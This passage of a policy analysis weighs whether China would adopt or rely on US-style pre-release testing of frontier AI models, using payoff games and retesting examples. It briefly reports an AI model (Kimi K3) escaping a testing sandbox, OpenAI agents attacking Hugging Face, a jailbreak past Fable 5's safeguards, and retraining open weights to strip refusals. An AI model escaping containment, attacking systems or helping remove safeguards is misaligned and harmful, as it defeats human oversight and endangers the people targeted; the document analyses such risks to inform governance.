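MacCarthy thinks the Chinese system would be easy to adapt, and he has a point about procedure. The CAC already receives files, checks results and makes developers wait, and TC260 revises its documents almost every year. But capability tests would need simulated networks, specialist staff and a pass mark that doesn't let many safe results offset a catastrophic one. A new standard alone would also not cover unreleased or downloadable models unless the CAC and the other issuing bodies changed the scope of the Measures.

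### A downloadable model with no public service

A laboratory in Shenzhen could train a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and post the weights on Hugging Face and a Chinese hosting site, without offering a chatbot or selling API access.

The Measures apply to those who provide the public with a service that generates content. The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, a programmable interface "etc." The laboratory offers a file that generates nothing until somebody runs it. Regulators might interpret "etc." to include downloads, but on the ordinary reading the laboratory doesn't have to file anything with them or run the content test. No binding pre-release rule requires it to test the model's hacking skills.

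Whether anyone has to file after that depends on who downloads the model and how they use it. If a company in Chengdu builds a public chatbot on the model, that company becomes the provider and has to assess and file its service. Its assessors will ask the model about separatism, discrimination and trade secrets, and may approve it without learning how well it can break into networks. A bank that runs the same model only for its own programmers doesn't have to file, because the use is internal. A criminal gang won't file, and it can retrain the model to remove any refusals the laboratory built in.

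The standard has rules for models that run on a user's own device. The user activates the service through an official channel, and the provider sends security updates whenever the device goes online. These rules assume that the provider stays connected to the device, as a phone maker does. The Shenzhen laboratory has no such connection to the devices running its downloaded weights. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users of open models can remove the safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy.

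If the laboratory later launches its own chatbot, it will have to file like the start-up in Hangzhou. Officials can then hold the chatbot back until they find its answers acceptable, but anyone can still download the weights.

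## Whether China would build a matching regime

To catch the Shenzhen laboratory's model, Chinese regulators would have to test what models can do, not just what they say, and extend the tests from public services to downloadable weights. They could write both rules, but whether they would want to depends on what they expect to gain and how much an American requirement would change that.

The argument that China would match has five premises:

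1. Beijing fears the same dangers as Washington.
2. It already has the administrative machinery to test for them.
3. Stricter rules at home would make its AI diplomacy more credible.
4. Ideas about AI safety have already crossed from West to East, so this one probably would too.
5. An American requirement would remove China's fear of falling behind if it tested.

Fear of AI's dangers and an existing regulatory system could lead China to test frontier models even if the United States never did. American certification would influence that choice most if China tends to borrow American ideas, or if it holds back from testing mainly because the United States doesn't test.

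### Shared fears

Chinese leaders have spoken often about the dangers of frontier AI this year. In July, Xi Jinping said that AI must always be under human control, as the Center for American Progress noted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In August, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official speech that included the line "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a "security barrier" around AI and more supervision of data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026).

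The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that China has a self-interested motive to build a matching regime. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule.

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay, objects that Americans too often assume China shares their concerns. He says Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and users who become dependent on AI companions, and that they think AI that rapidly improves itself is a long way off. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI replacing workers has risen sharply in China over two years and seems to extend to senior officials. An American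 safety certificate would not address any of these worries.

Chan does see limited signs of change on cyberattacks and runaway AI. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors, and Chinese officials soon recognized its implications for national security. A senior CAC official has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American breakouts.

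But a country that fears AI models that can hack may respond by building its own. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Chinese officials sought access to Mythos without success, and Chinese security companies complain that they have nothing comparable. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, expects whoever leads in building new offensive and defensive systems to win. So the premise is broadly true of cyberattacks, but the same fear gives China a reason to want more capable models as well as safer ones.

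### Administrative machinery

The premise that China has the regulatory machinery for a matching regime is the easiest to defend. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan credits Chinese regulators with building a flexible system of mandatory registration and testing over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. If regulators can make DeepSeek show that its chatbot handles 31 kinds of unwanted content, they can presumably also make it test whether the chatbot helps users with biological weapons.

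Chinese officials would have more trouble judging whether a chatbot's answers are dangerous than whether they are politically acceptable. An official can tell at once whether an answer about Tiananmen is acceptable, but it takes a virologist to tell whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone cause harm. Sheehan also notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States.

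Local politics could also weaken enforcement. Developers file first with a provincial office, and the province may want to protect a leading local company. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Provincial officials are probably less lenient on the content test, because they don't want to be held responsible for a subversive chatbot. They would probably have less reason to be strict about a model's hacking ability, which wouldn't embarrass them until someone used it.

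A new law could fix the narrow scope of the present rules. China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. A ChinaFile contributor compares drafts that legal scholars have already written. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draft would make developers liable for inadequate safety testing. The China University of Political Science and Law draft would make providers of foundation models liable for misuse they knew or should have known about, with exemptions for open source. Scholars' drafts sometimes influence legislation in China. A professor who led one for the personal information law in 2019 later helped write the law, which China adopted in 2021. But if a testing law included a similar open-source exemption, many of the Chinese models that worry Americans most would escape it.

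### Credibility abroad

China says it wants common rules. In October its top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that China and the US should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But as long as Chinese developers face no mandatory test for the dangers under discussion, Americans can easily reply that China won't hold back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

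One proposal is for China to pass a law at least as strong as California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Developers would have to write down which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model is dangerous. Its advocates think the law would be cheap, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe in China, and might persuade the US to resume negotiations. It would not match a US certification system, because SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass a test before release. But it would make the change the Chinese system most needs, which is to regulate developers rather than chatbot services.

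How much China would gain depends on whom it wants to persuade. Much of its diplomacy targets the United Nations and developing countries, and a government looking for cheap AI has little reason to ask whether Moonshot tested Kimi for biological risk. American officials do care about that, but they might not believe the results. Sheehan thinks detailed talks would at least show each side whether the other had thought seriously about a risk, even if neither could trust the other's claims. China would benefit more in this way from publishing its tests than from keeping them in a CAC file.

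The premise also has a more self-interested version. If Beijing thinks American laboratories are the most likely source of a disaster, it should want the United States to test, and it could remove Bessent's excuse by testing first. That gives China a fairly good reason to seek a bargain, but little reason to test without an American promise in return.

### Borrowed ideas and the 2024 commitments

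Sheehan says that Chinese AI policy specialists readily borrow and adapt good American ideas. The best-documented case of safety ideas spreading to China is a set of company promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the two texts were very similar and in places identical. In both, companies promise to have people attack their models to look for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety bodies.

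The Chinese version came from a think tank under the industry ministry and an industry alliance that the ministry guides, so it had some official weight. Singer sees it as part of a pattern in which China often launches a domestic project, in its own political vocabulary, shortly before it joins an international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. If China did match an American certificate, it would probably present the result as a Chinese idea.

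The Chinese commitments say more than the Seoul ones about data security and open-source models, but they have no equivalent focus on red lines, meaning capabilities too dangerous to accept without further safeguards. The Seoul signatories agreed to identify these red lines and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer thinks the Chinese government may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Under a certification system, a regulator enforces red lines, so this omission considerably weakens the premise.

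The companies' later record is mixed. The expanded commitments of July 2025 covered frontier risks, but by the end of that year none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DeepSeek also released the weights of its V3.2 model with no documented safety testing. It may have tested the model privately, but outsiders can't check. Singer had hoped for more, because the same alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. No binding rule on frontier dangers has followed in the two years since the December 2024 promises.

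Borrowing can also make testing seem less necessary. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026). He said they expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and security, and think they can "piggyback on that work". A developer that expects to adopt American safety methods later has less reason to pay for its own now.

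### The fear of falling behind

Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down but can't, because China won't. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed. If the United States made its developers wait for a certificate, the official would lose that excuse.

China is behind the US in AI, but the argument assumes that the two countries are in similar positions. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. A competitor in second place does not usually slow down when the leader does. Chan thinks Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap.

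The longer American certification takes, the more tempted China would be to skip testing and use the delay to catch up. A one-month test would do little to close a gap of many months, especially if American developers kept training their next model while they waited. A six-month wait would be much more tempting to exploit. An American requirement would therefore remove one Chinese reason for not testing, but could create another if the process were slow.

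### Growth, open weights and chips

China's economic plans are the first reason to doubt that it would match a US regime. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed to bring AI applications to 90 percent of broad parts of the economy within five years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December 2026 Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Officials who have to meet the adoption target will be wary of a test that can keep new models off the market.

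This priority may not last. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle since 2017 in which China has shifted between prioritizing growth and control as its view of its own technology and economy changed. If China regulates more when it is confident, its companies' success could eventually lead to more testing than American pressure would. Even Gao would allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and somebody would have to test for those abilities.

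The Party may also see frontier risk as an American problem. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably sees the main danger in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors, and believes its own laboratories are under control. This summer's incidents support that view, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. But the view is safe only while Chinese models are clearly weaker than American ones, and Kimi K3's escape from a British testing sandbox in August suggests the gap is already small.

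Open weights give China a reason not to match a US certification system. Chinese companies give away models that American companies would sell, and Xi has made openness central to China's AI strategy abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a Chinese scholar, urges the government to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A serious safety test would particularly hinder this strategy, because nobody can recall published weights and the regulator would have to be stricter with them than with a chatbot it could suspend the next day. However, some experts read Xi's July remarks as a hint that China might restrict open models if they became a security problem, so the policy could change.

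Finally, Americans often propose safety measures and chip controls together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower development, and for tighter limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation so that American companies would keep their lead while they slowed down. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead had to be and found that nobody had a clear answer. From Beijing, this looks like a request that China fall further behind before discussing safety. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts as saying that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down aim to contain China.

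MacCarthy's certificate doesn't depend on chip controls, so China could accept the tests and still object to the controls. But if Congress put both in one law, Chinese officials would find it much easier to denounce the law than to copy only its testing requirements.

### The Foreign Ministry's reply

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down and his claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the English version of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* uses the milder "threat narratives" instead of "fear-mongering".

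Many people took this as a refusal to cooperate on safety. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing of the issue and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. That seems right, because the question Guo was answering combined a safety proposal with an accusation against China.

He sounded different the next day, when he called on countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He pointed to the new version of China's safety framework and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not promise any test or delay on either day.

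Opinion outside the ministry is also more varied than the first reply suggests. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private conversations, some influential policy people expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in slowing down as one response. Such conversations are weak evidence of what a government will do, but they suggest that the question is still open.

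All of this evidence concerns a slowdown, whereas certification would delay a developer very little if its model passed quickly. A Chinese official could therefore reject Amodei's proposal and still support a test for hacking skills. Chinese state television came close to this position before the September talks between the two governments. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, it asked both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and asked the United States to prove first that its rules bound its own companies. The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. An American law that actually bound OpenAI and Anthropic would meet state television's condition better than a secret voluntary framework does.

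### A game with two countries

A simple game helps show which of these incentives would change China's decision. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to test their frontier models. Testing lowers a country's payoff by 3. An untested model lowers its own country's payoff by 2, through accidents and misuse, and the other country's by 4. A tested model does no harm. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

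If both countries test, each loses 3. If neither does, each loses 6, of which 2 comes from its own model and 4 from the other country's. If only the United States tests, it loses 7 (the 3 it spends on testing plus 4 from the Chinese model), and China loses 2.

China does better by not testing, whatever the United States does. It loses 2 instead of 3 if the United States tests, and 6 instead of 7 if the United States doesn't. The United States faces the same choice, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither tests and each loses 6, although each would lose only 3 if both tested.

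The two countries could escape this outcome by agreeing to test every new generation of models, with each to stop testing for good if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats saves 1 in the current round but is 3 worse off in every later round. The agreement holds as long as each country gives the next round at least a quarter of the weight it gives the current one, which is not a demanding condition when new models appear every few months. The agreement also requires each country to see whether the other has tested, but at present the United States keeps its framework secret and China doesn't publish its developers' results.

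China might also test without a bargain if the costs were different. The table shows China's losses under several assumptions.

| Assumption | If the US tests: China tests / skips | If the US skips: China tests / skips | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 / 2 | 7 / 6 | Never tests |
| Harm at home rises from 2 to 5 | 3 / 5 | 7 / 9 | Always tests |
| Harm at home stays at 2, and tested models earn a market benefit of 2 | 1 / 2 | 5 / 6 | Always tests |
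| Harm at home is 4, and a country that tests alone loses a further 2 by falling behind | 3 / 4 | 9 / 8 | Tests only if the US does |
| The same, but a country that skips alone also gains 2 by getting ahead | 3 / 2 | 9 / 8 | Never tests |

The harm to the other country, 4, never affects China's choice, because testing Chinese models doesn't reduce the harm from American ones, and Americans bear the harm that Chinese models do in America. China tests when the cost of testing is less than the harm it avoids at home plus any market benefit from having tested. With the original numbers, the cost exceeds the harm avoided at home by 1, so any market benefit above 1 is enough. Access to American customers is the obvious candidate.

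The last two rows concern the fear of falling behind. An American requirement leads China to test only if the harm at home is large enough to justify testing when America also tests, but too small to justify testing alone. Even then, the requirement fails if China sees an American delay as a chance to catch up. In the original game, an American requirement cuts China's loss from 6 to 2 and leaves America worse off, but doesn't change China's choice.

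Harm within China is therefore the indicator to watch, and there is some reason to think it is rising, since anyone there can download an open-weight Chinese model and a criminal can use it to attack a bank in Guangzhou as easily as one in Chicago. A serious attack of that kind would probably do more to advance Chinese testing than any American law.

The game leaves out a lot. It treats each country as a single actor, whereas Moonshot would pay for a test and the CAC would take the blame for a disaster. It gives both countries the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead and Chinese developers rely more on open weights. It assumes that a test removes all the danger, but a bad test could cost the full 3 and remove very little. It also assumes that both governments know the size of the harm, though much of their disagreement is about that. Finally, it leaves out pride, which might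 lead a Chinese leader to refuse a test that was plainly in China's interest if accepting it looked like obedience to Washington.

### Signs of a move towards matching

Speeches about human control would say little, because Chinese leaders already make them. So would another voluntary pledge or guide. TC260 issued a guide to using AI agents securely in July and consulted on another in September, and neither is a mandatory standard. Other developments would be more informative:

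- A draft AI law puts duties on whoever develops a frontier model, whether or not they offer it as a service, and doesn't exempt open weights.
- The mandatory standard for agents, now in preparation, includes tests for cyberattack and for escape from human control, with a separate pass mark for each, and developers must run them before release.
- Regulators require companies to report serious incidents. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, called for this at the Hong Kong forum. It wouldn't be a test, but it would give officials a record of harm at home.
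- DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot publishes the results of dangerous-capability evaluations with a new model, including the bad ones.
- The CAC names laboratories that may carry out such tests and that have no stake in the companies they examine.
- A Chinese company finishes a strong open-weight model and holds back the weights because a regulator has refused permission on cyber or biological grounds.

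## Whether China would rely on US certificates

MacCarthy suggested that China might "piggy-back" on American testing, which could mean at least three things. A Chinese regulator could accept an American certificate for a model used in China. A Chinese developer could get an American certificate in order to sell abroad, whether or not Chinese officials took notice. Or China could accept no certificates and still benefit from American testing, because its engineers can read the published methods and a tested American model is less likely to attack a Chinese bank.

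A Chinese regulator that accepted American certificates would not have to build simulated networks or hire virologists to test models itself, and it would benefit from testers who have more experience with frontier safety than its own. A Chinese developer with an American certificate could keep its American customers. China could also learn from published testing methods at almost no cost and without anyone's agreement.

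Official acceptance of US certificates would save developers less work than it seems to, though, because China doesn't currently require them to test for dangerous capabilities. For a certificate to replace any required work, the CAC would first have to demand evidence that a model can't, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, and then agree to accept American evidence. China would therefore have to match part of the US system before it could rely on it.

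### American models on sale in China

To rely on US certificates, a Chinese regulator would also need American models to approve, but the leading American developers don't offer theirs in mainland China. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* omits the mainland and Hong Kong, and OpenAI may block an account that connects from an unlisted place. China had long blocked ChatGPT, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, but Chinese developers could still build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). OpenAI closed that route on 9 July 2024, as it had announced it would (Caixin, *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries*, 2024).

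Google also omits mainland China and Hong Kong from its list of places where the Gemini API is available. It directs developers in unlisted places to Vertex AI, its cloud service, so some businesses may still be able to use Gemini.

Anthropic has the strictest policy. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban on China to any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based there, wherever it operates. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba can't use Claude. Anthropic feared that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to train competing models. A certificate showing that Claude won't help make a pathogen would not remove either fear.

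If the American companies changed their minds, they would still have to complete a filing with the CAC, as DeepSeek does, before offering a chatbot to the public. Chinese companies might not welcome the competition. The absence of American products spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Some people in China do use American models through a VPN or a proxy service, according to The News' *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). No regulator has let those models in, so the question of relying on US certificates does not apply to them. On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database warned that certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic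 replied that the code was meant to detect prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude. The database told users to uninstall the affected versions or update to a newer one, according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide*. That advice is milder than in MacCarthy's account, where the authorities told people to avoid Anthropic's models altogether.

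That leaves American open-weight models and Chinese models. Chinese companies can download open-weight models from American companies such as Meta and Nvidia and build services on them. The CAC could accept an American certificate for the underlying model and test only the finished service's answers. It could also accept American certificates for Chinese models, if Moonshot and others had obtained them to sell in the United States. Certificates for Chinese models would cover far more of what people in China use, but the CAC would then be letting an American body judge a Chinese product for Chinese users, which would be very hard to defend in Beijing.

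### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend their systems.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access to both models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use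 of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, which turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wrote that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users.

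The US government's withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners on 12 June is a strong argument against China relying on American certificates, although Chinese users lost little because Anthropic already barred them. The government had helped to test the model's safeguards before launch, and it still withdrew the model within days, for a reason it didn't explain. A Shanghai hospital that had installed a certified American model on the CAC's assurance could lose it just as suddenly. In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务*, a note for the consultancy Gartner, the analysts Zhao, Chen and Yu (2026) told Chinese technology chiefs that the suspension showed why China needs AI under its own control, and advised them not to depend on a single model.

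The end of the suspension also produced the closest thing so far to an American approval. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and that this would help "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Chinese officials seem very unlikely to accept an approval with that purpose.

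American officials were also deciding who could have a model, which is a separate question from whether it is safe. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Unless a certificate came with a promise of supply, a Chinese buyer could not use it to judge whether the model would still be available next month.

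### An American certificate for Kimi

A Chinese developer has a simpler reason to want an American certificate, because it already has American users. The coding company Cursor built Composer 2 partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Alibaba's Qwen models account for more than half of open-source model downloads worldwide, according to Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*. If American hosts could carry only certified models, Moonshot would need a certificate before they could carry the weights of its next Kimi.

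MacCarthy's proposal puts the legal duty on the host, so either the host or Moonshot could ask for the test. Hugging Face hosts too many models to pay to test them all. Moonshot would probably apply, but only because it also sells access to Kimi. A laboratory that only gives its model away earns nothing from downloads and might do without American hosts. In that case, an American company that depends on the model, as Cursor does on Kimi, would have more reason to pay for the test than the laboratory would.

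Moonshot would give the auditor the weights, instructions for running them and the results of its own tests. Secrecy is a serious obstacle for closed models, but it matters less here because Moonshot is about to publish the weights. The auditor would put the weights' digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, on the certificate.

Chinese law could stop Moonshot from handing the weights over. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. They would apply to transferring the technology itself or running it on servers abroad. The controls would therefore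 seem to cover sending unpublished weights to an American auditor. The auditor could still use the API, but that alone wouldn't let them retrain the model to see what a criminal might turn it into, so they might have to work on Moonshot's computers in Beijing.

According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. A Chinese developer may therefore need its own government's permission before an American certificate is useful. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, under the draft, China could also restrict the overseas deployment of models it considers "world-leading". Moonshot could therefore pass the American test and still not be allowed to export its models.

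The two governments' rules on cyberattacks would push developers in the same direction. The October draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report that since then Tencent has reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot has done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen. A model with weaker hacking abilities should pass an American cyber test more easily. It isn't clear how much the draft contributed to these decisions. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

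#### After someone modifies the model

The certificate would cover the file that Moonshot submitted, but users of open models often retrain them. When Cursor turns Kimi into a coding assistant, the file's fingerprint changes, so the certificate would no longer apply. Auditors would have to examine thousands of Qwen variants if every modified version needed its own test. Extending the original certificate to all modified versions would avoid that work, but it would also certify a copy of Kimi that a gang had retrained to stop refusing hacking requests.

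One solution is for the auditor to retrain Kimi to remove its refusals before testing it. Kimi would pass only if this version couldn't do serious harm. This would favour models that lack a dangerous ability over models that have it but are trained to refuse harmful requests. It would also be a much harder test than closed models face, and Chinese developers, who publish most of the strong open models, would probably call it discrimination. They would be partly right, but the danger is real and nobody can patch a downloaded copy. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

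Even that test has a limit, because a determined user can remove a model's refusals and also train new abilities into it. A regulator might require a new certificate after any substantial retraining. Cursor would probably comply with that rule, but the gang wouldn't.

#### Hosts and app stores

Hugging Face could easily compare each uploaded file with a list of certified fingerprints. But people often compress models to run on cheaper computers, and a compressed copy has a different fingerprint and nearly the same abilities. A host that accepted only listed fingerprints would therefore block many harmless files, but relying on uploaders' descriptions instead would let through renamed copies of banned models.

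A cloud provider can check the models in its own catalogue, but it would have to inspect customers' private files to check the models they load onto rented machines. Most AI apps send the user's question to a server, where the developer can replace the model without changing the app, so an app store would depend on the developer's word and occasional spot checks.

An American hosting rule would also affect people in China, whatever their government thought of certificates. Thorbecke notes that GitHub is one of the few major Western sites still accessible there. If GitHub had to remove an uncertified model, Chinese programmers would lose access to that copy too.

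### Why a regulator might test again

Even if a Chinese regulator had certified models to consider and trusted the American testers completely, it could have good reason to repeat the test.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The American test catches 80 of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. It passes 920 models, and 20 of those, or 2.2%, are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but any test that misses some dangerous models will leave them among the models that pass.

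If China ran a second test that was just as good and whose mistakes were independent of the American test's, it would catch 16 of the remaining 20 dangerous models, leaving 4 among 904, or 0.4%. If the Chinese test shared most of the American test's blind spots, it might catch only 5, leaving 15 among 915, or 1.6%. A weaker but independent test could do better than that. If it caught half of the 20, it would leave 10 among 910, or 1.1%.

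The result changes if the certifier isn't honest. Suppose the American testers find 80 dangerous models but certify 10 of them anyway and tell nobody. Now 930 models have certificates, and 30 of them are dangerous.

| China's second test | Dangerous models left if the certifier is honest | Dangerous models left if it conceals 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 920 (2.2%) | 30 of 930 (3.2%) |
| Independent, catches 80% | 4 of 904 (0.4%) | 6 of 906 (0.7%) |
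| Independent, catches 50% | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 15 of 915 (1.6%) |
| Close copy of the American test | 15 of 915 (1.6%) | 15 of 915 (1.6%) |

A copy of the American test is poor at catching honest mistakes because it tends to repeat them. It should still catch all 10 concealed models, since the American test caught them. A regulator can therefore rerun the American test if it mainly fears deceit, but it should design its own if it mainly fears error.

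Retesting has drawbacks that the table leaves out. With an honest certifier, China would run 920 tests to find 16 dangerous models, or about 58 tests for each one. With the copied test, it would run 184 for each. If the second test also wrongly failed 2% of the 900 safe models, China would block 18 safe models to stop 16 dangerous ones. There are also fewer than 1,000 frontier models. With 50 submissions a year and the same rates, the American test would miss about one dangerous model annually. A regulator might reasonably skip the retest if that model could cause only embarrassment, but not if it could help start an epidemic.

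Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way that they had missed. Anthropic, which has an interest in playing down the finding, says it was minor and that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Even if Anthropic is right, the case shows that extensive testing can miss something that another team finds with a different approach.

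There is no public evidence that American testers have concealed a dangerous result. The worry that they might has some basis, however, because the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered, also spies on China. Chinese officials already fear that the United States could use Mythos to find software flaws and target Chinese interests, according to two sources cited in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

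US testers could also certify a model honestly but not tell China about software flaws the model found during testing. A test of hacking ability may uncover real flaws in software that Chinese banks and power companies use. If China ran the test itself, it might find them too.

### Political content and control

No American safety test would check what a model says about Taiwan or the Communist Party. The CAC would therefore run its content-security test on an American model even if it accepted the safety certificate in full, and the developer would still have to file and wait.

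The two approvals could also interfere with each other. An unmodified American model would probably fail the Chinese content test, which it couldn't pass just by refusing political questions. OpenAI could retrain the model until it passed, but the American auditor wouldn't have certified the retrained version. OpenAI could instead filter the answers outside the model, but a filter can block a bad answer more easily than it can write a good one, so OpenAI might well need to retrain the model too.

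Beijing's broader objection would be about control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech, which many people remember for praising openness, also called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. Whatever it decides, a US certificate would give China little control, because Americans would write the standard, choose the auditors and decide when to withdraw approval.

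China could limit that loss of control by accepting only failing results. If a model failed the American test, the CAC would keep it out of China, and if it passed, the CAC would test it again. This would be safer than accepting certificates, but in the example above it would save only 80 tests out of 1,000. It would also be risky with Chinese models, because American officials could fail one to protect an American competitor.

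### Learning from American tests

China can learn from American tests without resolving any of this. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it reported publicly that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration attack. That gave Moonshot and the CAC a free, if limited, test result from an American competitor.

Anthropic also proposed a way to score "jailbreaks", the techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The score would depend on how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. A Chinese regulator could adopt this scale without asking permission or recognising any American body.

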